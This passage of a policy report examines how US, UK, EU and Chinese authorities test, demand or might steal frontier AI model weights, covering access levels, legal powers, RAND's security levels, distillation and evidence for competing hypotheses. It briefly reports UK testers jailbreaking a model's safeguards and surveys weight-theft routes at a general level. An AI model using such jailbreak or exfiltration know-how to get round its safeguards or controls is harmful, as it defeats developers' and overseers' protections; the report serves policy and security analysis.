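| China | Registration rules; intelligence and data laws | Questioning the model, probably level 1 | Level 5 | Registration before launch; security requests at any time |

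### Britain's voluntary tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, evaluates models before and after release with developers' voluntary cooperation. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute was getting early access to the main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he also said legislation could eventually play a part.

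Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest description of what the testers receive. Anthropic gave both institutes a range of models, "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". They also got "helpful-only" variants, which answer requests that the ordinary model would refuse, and live scores from the classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic shared documents on how its safeguards worked and where they were weak. The institutes had access at several stages of development, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

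OpenAI gave testers similarly extensive access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it supplied helpful-only variants and let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning. The AI Security Institute wrote that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that were not public.

The testers had level 2 access, with unusually good information about the safeguards. None of these accounts mentions weights, and the testers did not need them for this work. Classifiers normally run on the developer's servers, so the natural way to test whether they catch an attack is to send it through the developer's system.

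Tests of hacking ability don't require weights either. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An institute can run a test like this with the simulated network on its own machines and the model on the developer's. The institute's software describes the situation to the model, the model replies with a command, and the software runs the command on the simulated network and sends back the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of attempts.

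The government keeps much of the testing secret. In March 2026, Narayan declined to say which models UK AISI could use, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). So the institute may have held a closed model's weights without saying so, perhaps to study the model's internals. But Anthropic listed in some detail what it had supplied, and handing over the weights would have been a much bigger step than anything on the list, so the institute had probably not received Anthropic's weights by September 2025.

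Little public information exists on how long the tests last. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote in June 2026 that his colleagues got past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within a few hours. They spent two more days extending the method to some multi-step tasks, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This was only one part of the institute's work on the model. Still, setting up a private copy could take longer than a test that lasts a few days.

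### The interruption of June 2026

A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She spoke four days after the US export order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off both models, and confirmed that they were unavailable worldwide.

Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, wrote that the order blocked the institute from systems "it was actively evaluating". His security blog gives no source for this, and the minister did not say it, but it is probably true. The tests before release were over, but three days before the order Davies had described only "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds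 of request), so his team presumably wanted to continue. In July, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee said that the US had delayed Britain's access to advanced models, and Narayan did not dispute it, according to the transcript of the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

If UK AISI lost the models when Anthropic switched them off, it probably used them through accounts and had no copy of the weights. The loss would be stronger evidence than the similar episode at the NSA, because the US government could order the NSA to stop using a copy but had no such authority over a British agency. Other explanations are possible but less simple. The US government could have asked Britain to stop using a copy, and Britain might have complied to protect the relationship. The institute could also have had a copy under a licence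 that Anthropic suspended.

Britain's access was interrupted again in September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI for testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites an official who told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Under that policy, Britain would have to wait for the US but could still test models before release. UK AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, possibly after US officials had finished their own tests.

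On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Holding the weights of Mythos 5 would have protected Britain in June, but not in September, when the dispute was over a newer model.

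Britain would have to train its own frontier model to be sure of having one right after training. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a British model costing "millions of pounds, not billions". A model that cheap would probably be far from the frontier. Narayan told the Commons committee that the government would rather become strong in areas such as chip design, so that other countries depend on Britain in turn, than spend heavily on a frontier language model. Such strengths might give Britain more bargaining power over access, but they would not give it a copy of anyone's model.

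### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act gives the European Commission unusually early notice of large models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk (the potential to cause harm on a very large scale) if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that the model will meet it.

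Developers plan their computing well in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model earlier than the US government does under its voluntary scheme. But the developer only has to send information showing that the model meets the condition, not the model itself.

The Commission's AI Office can request documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Developers must keep technical documentation on each model, including its architecture, its number of parameters and the computing power used to train it. An official could use the parameter count to estimate the size of a closed model's weights file, which outsiders usually can't do.

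Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Source code sets out a model's calculation but does not include the weights. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have named the weights, the most valuable part of a model, if they had meant to include them. The Commission could reply that the word "including" makes source code only an example. The Commission has the better argument, because evaluating a model's internals is plainly evaluating the model, and doing so requires access to more than code.

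The Commission adopted that position in its evaluation rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, officials may request several kinds of access, including "access to model weights", source code, the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

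### Whether access to weights means a copy

The rules do not specify whether "access to model weights" means that officials can inspect the weights on the developer's machines (level 3) or take a copy (level 5).

Several details suggest that the drafters were mainly thinking of access to models on the developer's machines. The Commission can set minimum speeds for its access and order the developer to switch off logs of what officials do. Neither power would be much use if the model ran on the Commission's own computers. The rules on sending information to the Commission cover signed documents, which in exceptional cases can be sent by registered mail or delivered by hand, and do not mention model files.

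The power over logs also gives a European evaluator less reason to take a copy of the model. The evaluator could keep its questions secret by having the developer switch off its logs, although it would have to trust the developer to do so.

Even so, the wording does not rule out a copy. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and some purposes could justify a transfer, such as testing how easily a thief could remove a model's safeguards. Some of a developer's own engineers can presumably copy the weights, so employee-level access might include permission to copy them. The Commission would then have to protect the copy as a trade secret. Article 78 of the Act also requires it to delete data it no longer needs. A European copy would therefore be temporary, and the Commission could not properly pass it to an intelligence service.

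An American developer might be unable to comply with such a request, because US officials could use export law to forbid it from sending the weights abroad. It would then have to choose between breaking US law and risking a European fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Inspection on the developer's machines in the US would avoid moving the weights, but a strict enough export order could forbid the inspection too.

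It is also uncertain how early the Commission could use these powers. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The implementing rules partly support this, because they let the Commission urgently prevent a model from reaching the market. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU. A developer that kept a newly trained model for its own staff, with no plan to sell it in the EU, could argue that the Commission had no right to evaluate it.

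### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

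All of these were requests for information. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell among others, that urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories apparently knew of no evaluation under the new powers. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has been asking experts how to carry out "embedded evaluations". This suggests that the office was still working out its methods.

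Developers may resist giving the AI Office the kind of access they give UK AISI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that AI companies are reluctant because the office is a regulator. Evidence from a European evaluation could lead to a fine, whereas UK AISI can help a company fix a weakness but cannot punish it. Britain has therefore had much more hands-on access to unreleased models than the EU, despite having no legal right to it.

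### Registration and testing in China

China's main rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers most public chatbots. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had registered 439 generative AI services by 30 June 2025, according to MLex (2025). Local offices had recorded another 233 applications that used registered models.

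An algorithm filing states the form of the service, its field of use and the type of algorithm, and includes the company's self-evaluation, according to the Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. For generative AI, the company also submits a report on its own safety assessment. The 2024 technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in translation from ETO AGORA, sets out what that assessment must cover.

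Much of that assessment consists of asking the model questions. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, another translation of the document, includes rules for two sets of test questions. One set, which should contain at least 2,000 questions, checks the content of the model's answers, and the other checks whether the model refuses questions it should refuse. The document lists 31 risks, ranging from discrimination and copyright infringement to violations of "core socialist values". The company has to describe its training data and safeguards, but the document does not require it to submit the model's weights.

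The company files with its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the central CAC for approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang describes lawyers' observations that many firms only have to register, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied, and a company might give them more than the rules require.

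### Accounts or files

Chinese officials also test models themselves. According to The Decoder, the CAC has required companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to submit their models for testing, and it examines the models' answers to politically sensitive questions. As with CAISI, "submit" could mean sending the model file or giving officials an account. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had visited a company in Hangzhou and audited its model in a conference room there, which suggests that at least some testers use the model at the company.

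The purpose of the CAC's tests also makes it more likely that it uses an account rather than a copy of the weights. The CAC wants to know what the public will see, so it needs the finished service, including the keyword filters that block forbidden subjects. A copy of the weights would lack those filters, so an ordinary account is better for this test. British and American testers, by contrast, often want a model without its safeguards, to find out how dangerous it could be.

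Level 1 is therefore the most likely access level for registration tests. Article 19 of the Interim Measures could justify more access, because it requires companies under inspection to explain their training data and algorithms and to provide necessary technical and data support. An inspector might claim that this requirement covers the weights, but there is no public record of such a demand.

Registration also comes too late to give the CAC a model right after training, because a company must first adjust the model until it gives acceptable answers and then wait for approval. The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a new model that only the company's staff can use would normally not need to be registered.

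### What China's security laws could compel

No public case shows a Chinese intelligence agency using the law to obtain a model's weights. The laws are broad, but whether an agency could use them this way can only be inferred from their wording.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this cooperation. Article 16 allows their officers, if they have approval and show identification, to consult or collect relevant files, materials and items. A model's weights file could easily count as one of these.

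The Data Security Law of 2021 fits model weights even better, because it defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies need approval under strict procedures, but the law does not exempt model weights.

A Chinese developer would have far less hope of defeating a state security agency in court than Anthropic had against the Department of War, though it could point out that "in accordance with law" is a limit and that the intelligence law also protects organisations' lawful rights. The secrecy rule would also discourage it from making a demand public. The lack of any reported demand is therefore weak evidence that there has been none.

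Chinese agencies could probably obtain a copy of any model trained in China, at any stage. This judgement is about their powers and does not show that they collect each new model when its training ends.

### Models that China publishes anyway

Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the state can download those models like everyone else. An early copy gives an agency an advantage only until the developer publishes the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and its weights separately, so that period included the gap between the two releases. It is unclear whether publishing weights requires registration, because the Interim Measures regulate services and a weights file alone may not count as one.

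An agency might still want models that companies have not published. These could include the raw model from the end of pretraining, which companies do not always publish, and models that a company has decided to keep closed, as ByteDance has mostly done with the models behind its Doubao chatbot. An agency could also ask a company to delay or cancel publication of a model with unusual hacking abilities.

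In some cases the state has the weights because a state body trained the model. China Telecom, which is state-owned, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory have both built large language models. They hold every checkpoint from the first day of training, so no transfer or legal demand is needed. A security agency doesn't necessarily get a copy too, but if it wanted one, it would be asking another part of the state.

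These powers apply only to models trained in China, which are not the most capable in the world. The Economist, quoted by Paganini, put China "probably about a year behind" the US in June 2026, and other estimates of the gap are shorter. An early copy of a Chinese model could therefore be less capable than an American model already on sale. The weights of the best American models would be worth more to a Chinese agency, but Chinese law cannot make an American company hand them over.

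## Taking weights in secret

An intelligence agency that cannot buy a model's weights or demand them by law could still steal them. Chinese agencies are in that position with American models, as are US agencies with Chinese companies' closed models. In NSPM-11, the White House told US intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting foreign AI technologies, including models, that threaten national security. A government could also steal weights from a company in its own country.

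Unlike pre-release testing, theft does not depend on whether a company plans to release a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A thief already inside the company's network could have copied even that model on the day its training ended.

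### Ways to reach the file

In a report on protecting model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 attack methods and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Broadly, a thief can break in, use an insider, go through a supplier or intercept the weights in transit.

An intruder gets into the company's network through a software flaw or a stolen password, then tries to reach a machine that can read the weights. Defenders are more likely to notice terabytes of weights leaving the network than a few documents.

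An agency can also bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own recruit hired. The danger grows with the number of staff who can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number cut to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

Suppliers include the cloud companies whose staff run the buildings and machines. While a model is running, its weights are unencrypted in the accelerators' memory unless the hardware protects them. In a smaller breach, contractors at a vendor used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation but did not take the weights.

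Developers also send weights between sites, for instance when they start serving a model from another data centre. In 2013 The Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied data passing between Google's and Yahoo's data centres overseas. Google then encrypted those links. Encryption would protect a weights file from the same kind of tap, but the case shows that a US agency has secretly taken data from American companies before.

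### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login and a record of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
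| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the weights. SL4 covers attackers who can run more than a hundred operations a year, while SL5 covers the few operations that a top power gives its highest priority. Stealing the weights of the world's best model could well be one of them.

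RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation.

### How well developers protect their weights

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes a stricter security standard meant to prevent the theft of weights. A critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the policy behind it. The standard covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, as well as untargeted state campaigns, but not attacks by sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state, so it was roughly an SL3 goal.

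According to the post, the "corporate espionage teams" in the policy must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is a fair point, because all three offer Claude through their clouds and so are already much closer to the weights than an ordinary rival.

Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. He also reports that the company recommends SL4 to the industry, though this doesn't show that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

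Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These measures make intrusion and insider theft harder, but Anthropic did not claim they would stop a state.

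Outside assessments are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an AI security newsletter article, puts frontier companies at about SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) suggests only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. In *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Any company where they still do would fail SL2.

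*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that the companies are difficult to compare because they follow different standards. Still, none of these sources suggests that a frontier developer had reached SL5, so a leading intelligence agency that made one company's weights a top priority could probably get them.

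### No confirmed theft by a state

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted the weights online. In 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

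In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned details of its technology. Such details can help a rival build a better model, but they don't let anyone run OpenAI's models.

The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. Advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years, according to RAND, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet. California's SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

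### Why distillation does not produce a copy

Much of the public argument about China "stealing" American models concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone sends the original model a large number of questions $x_1, \dots, x_m$, collects its answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and adjusts the weights $\phi$ of a second model to make this sum as small as possible:

$L(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log q(y_i \mid x_i; \phi)$

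Here $q$ is the probability that the second model gives to the original's answer. The calculation does not use the original's weights, $\theta$. The second model can have a different number of weights and a different design, and it may do much worse on subjects that the questions did not cover, whereas a true copy would have all the original's abilities.

People can occasionally work out a few of a model's real weights by asking it questions. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models this way, but not the other layers.

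In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Both accusations are about misusing accounts, which give level 1 access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) likewise lists distillation as a misuse of its service, alongside scams and influence operations.

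If anything, the campaigns suggest that the companies did not have the weights. With a copy of Claude, they could have produced as many answers as they liked on their own machines, with no risk that Anthropic would notice and close their accounts. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have a copy that it has not shared with the companies.

Distillation also comes too late to capture a model right after training. It requires querying a running service, so an outsider normally has to wait for the release or get into an early-access programme.

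### Government help with security

RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. A company that wants to protect its weights from Chinese spies may therefore have to work more closely with American intelligence agencies. NSPM-11 calls for such partnerships with "willing" companies, including shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff.

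Companies and government agencies can share threat information without giving officials access to the weights. For example, an agency might warn companies about a current phishing campaign, and the companies would check their networks and report what they found.

Staff vetting gives the government more information about the company. Mitch and colleagues describe full security clearances, which are open only to US citizens, and lighter checks that could also cover foreign researchers. In a third version, the company submits names and gets back only a pass or fail.

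Officials come closest to taking weights in secret during attack exercises. Government teams can use classified knowledge of foreign spies' methods to imitate them, and can spend months doing so. A CISA team spent eight months on an exercise against one federal agency. At an AI company, a realistic exercise would include looking for a way to reach the weights, and RAND's SL4 calls for regular practice attempts to steal them.

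This help could plausibly become a way to get the weights. The NSA, which wants access to all the models, breaks into networks as well as defending them. An exercise would show the agency where the weights are and which defences fail. Vetting could give officials files on the people who can access the weights, including debts or family ties that a recruiter could exploit. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had used security help for a hidden purpose before, by putting a weakness into an encryption standard it helped write. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

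Even so, a security partnership would be an awkward cover for theft, because the company's security staff would know that government hackers were on the network and would be watching them. They would watch especially closely in the "purple team" exercises that Mitch and colleagues suggest as a first step, where attackers and defenders work side by side. The attackers can show that the weights could be stolen by reaching a dummy file, without copying the real one. If the company caught them taking the weights, the agency could lose the company's cooperation, which it relies on for new models and for engineers who know how to run them. US agencies can also get installed copies by contract, as the Department of War did with Claude.

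Mitch and colleagues expect that some companies will hesitate to let government testers in because they want to protect their intellectual property and their customers' privacy, and because a discovered weakness could bring more official scrutiny.

A partnership with an AI company is more likely to help a government steal model weights later than to be a theft itself. An agency that already knew the company's defences could use that knowledge to take the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies have a "significantly harder time" protecting weights in countries where intelligence services are willing to run domestic operations. There is no public evidence that a US agency has secretly taken weights from an AI developer.

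### Each copy is another target

A simple calculation shows how the risk of theft grows when a government, or anyone else, holds another copy. Suppose a model's weights are stored at $n$ sites, and each site has the same chance $p$ of losing them to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft at one site makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is

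$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$

Nobody has published a reliable value for $p$, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| Sites | Chance of a theft if $p$ = 2% | Chance of a theft if $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 64.2% |

Real sites are not independent, because they often share software, suppliers and security rules, so one flaw can expose several of them at once. Thefts therefore come in clusters, which makes the chance of at least one theft lower than the formula gives for the same $p$. If all the sites fail together or not at all, ten sites at 2% each carry a total risk of 2%, not the formula's 18.3%. But a thief who learns the defences at one site may find the next one easier to break into.

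Sites also differ in security, and thieves look for the weakest. If five sites each have a 2% risk of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one is 9.6%. Adding a sixth site with a 10% risk raises that chance to 18.6%, slightly more than adding five more 2% sites would.

A government site could be more or less secure than the developer's own. A classified network has no internet connection, and RAND's SL5 requires protection equal to that of top-secret material. But intelligence agencies have lost valuable files too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A stolen model with strong hacking abilities could do similar harm. An encrypted copy carries much less risk if only the developer holds the key.

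The extra risk also depends on when the government gets its copy. In the example where each site has a 2% chance of theft, a model already running at 20 sites has a 33.2% chance of being stolen, and a government copy raises that to 34.6%. Right after training, the weights may be at only one site, and a government copy would nearly double the risk, from 2% to just under 4%.

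## What evidence would settle the question

The public evidence about US agencies and closed American models leaves three main possibilities:

- *Hypothesis A:* at least one agency routinely receives the weights of new frontier models within days of the end of post-training.
- *Hypothesis B:* agencies receive copies of selected models for classified use, mostly around or after release.
- *Hypothesis C:* agencies only use models that companies keep on their own systems.

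A is true if even one agency routinely receives copies of models right after training. B is true if no agency does but some closed models are on government networks. A single early copy, such as the one the NSA may have had of Mythos, fits B because A requires a routine. B also includes copies that a contractor runs for an agency. If only copies that an agency can duplicate itself counted, most of the known installations would move from B to C.

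### What to look for

| Evidence | If A is true | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Government tests on government machines soon after training, or no mention | Tests through the company's service; perhaps a note on government editions | Tests through the company's service |
| Contracts and budgets | Delivery dates tied to the end of training; chips ready for each new model | Licences to install named models | Subscriptions and cloud accounts |
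| Court filings | Descriptions of deliveries before release, probably sealed | Descriptions of installed models that the developer can't reach | Descriptions of accounts that the developer can close |
| Securities filings | A warning about government copies of unreleased models, unless classified | A warning about installations the company can't monitor | General warnings about government customers |
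| Inspector-general and congressional reports | Findings about a store of unreleased models | Audits of particular installations | Audits of spending and data handling |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Refusals even to confirm that records exist | Redacted licences and security approvals | Ordinary purchase records |
| Custody logs | Entries within days of training, for one model after another | Entries for a few models, mostly near or after release | No entries for closed models |
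| Staff testimony | People on both sides describe a standing procedure | People describe individual installations | People describe accounts |

Court filings are the most trustworthy source in the table that the public can often read. Lying in a sworn declaration is a crime, and the opposing side has a reason to check what it says. But the parties address only what is in dispute, which in the Anthropic cases included whether the company could interfere with installed models, but not how soon after training those models arrived. Judges can also seal filings, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case.

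System cards are easier to read but less complete, because developers choose what goes into them. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets them redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or national security. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, so state investigators might be able to get it later.

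A contract could settle much of the question if it became public. In May 2026, the White House was finalising one that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the arrangement, and the White House wanted it as a template for other companies. The contract included a clause restricting use, which barred the model from processing Americans' data. A clause on who may copy the weights, or when the company must deliver new versions, would help distinguish A from B.

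Computing budgets are weaker evidence. OpenAI has urged the government to have computing capacity in place before it needs it, and cited Los Alamos as a successful example. An agency would need such a reserve to run a model it received right after training, but the reserve would also be useful for running one it received later.

Freedom-of-information requests to the NSA are unlikely to settle the question. In 2010 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the agency for records of its dealings with Google after a Chinese cyberattack on the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. The agency would probably respond to a request about model weights in the same way whether or not it had them. A request to the Department of Energy, which oversees Los Alamos, is more promising.

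Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can see classified records, but they usually publish only part of what they find. Members of Congress sometimes reveal more in passing. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. Twelve days later, an official confirmed to reporters the weaker claim that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Neither statement establishes where the model was running, though attacking an isolated network would have been awkward without a copy of the model inside it.

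Custody logs would be the most direct evidence of when a government received a model. Whoever operates the machines could alter the logs, but the developer's own transfer records provide a check. If both show the same hash on the same day, anyone faking the date would have had to falsify both.

Staff could explain the logs. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If so, they probably know whether Mythos runs on the NSA's own machines. Their presence slightly favours B over C, since the NSA would need less on-site help to use an account on Anthropic's servers. But people with clearances can go to prison for revealing secrets, and whistleblower laws mainly protect them when they go to inspectors general or the intelligence committees, not the press.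 Anonymous testimony is also easy to invent, so two witnesses from different organisations who gave the same dates would be much more convincing than one.

### Anthropic's securities filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can sue over important omissions from a prospectus, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*, reported that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, and listed the fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation among the five that stood out.

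A warning about nationalisation concerns what the government might do in future, so it is not evidence that an agency already has a copy. But nationalisation would be another way for the government to get the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) points out that two special shares, one held by a trust and the other by a company owned by the founders, will together control Anthropic. Neither share carries a claim on Anthropic's economic value, so the government might be able to seize both for much less than the company's full worth of around $1.4 trillion, although the shareholders would sue.

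The government could then get every new checkpoint the day training ended. It could hardly take control in secret, because the trust and the founders would know, and a listed company must report a change of control within four business days. The absence of any such report is strong evidence against this route.

The absence of a passage about a voluntary handover would prove much less. Securities rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings. A company instead files a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can protect sensitive material it receives. The commission also doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states.

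Anthropic also has a commercial reason to disclose no more than it must. Hard Reset's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) quotes the company warning that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". Under the incident-reporting rule Anthropic proposed in June, removing weights is an incident only if it is unauthorised, so willingly giving an agency a copy would not by itself count as one.

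### How to read a denial

When journalists revealed the PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, several technology companies denied giving the government "direct access" to their servers. The denials were defensible, because the companies were sending data about particular accounts to the NSA in response to legal orders. But many readers took the denials to mean that the companies supplied no data at all.

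The tense of a denial also matters. In October 2013, after reports that the US had tapped Angela Merkel's phone, the White House said that it "is not monitoring and will not monitor" the German chancellor's communications, but it did not deny having done so in the past.

A developer could similarly say that it "does not give the government its weights" when a cloud contractor holds the copy, or when the file is encrypted and the developer keeps the key. The developer might not count Los Alamos as "the government", because a private company manages the laboratory. It might also mean only its commercial models, not a special edition like Claude Gov. A statement that no agency has "access" to unreleased models would also rule out testing, but CAISI's tests show that it would be false for several companies.

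Positive statements need the same care. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government partly lifted the June restrictions, Anthropic said it was working to "provision" approved organisations and "restore their access" to Mythos 5. Those organisations were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, so the statement is not good evidence about how the NSA used the model, even though the wording suggests reopening accounts.

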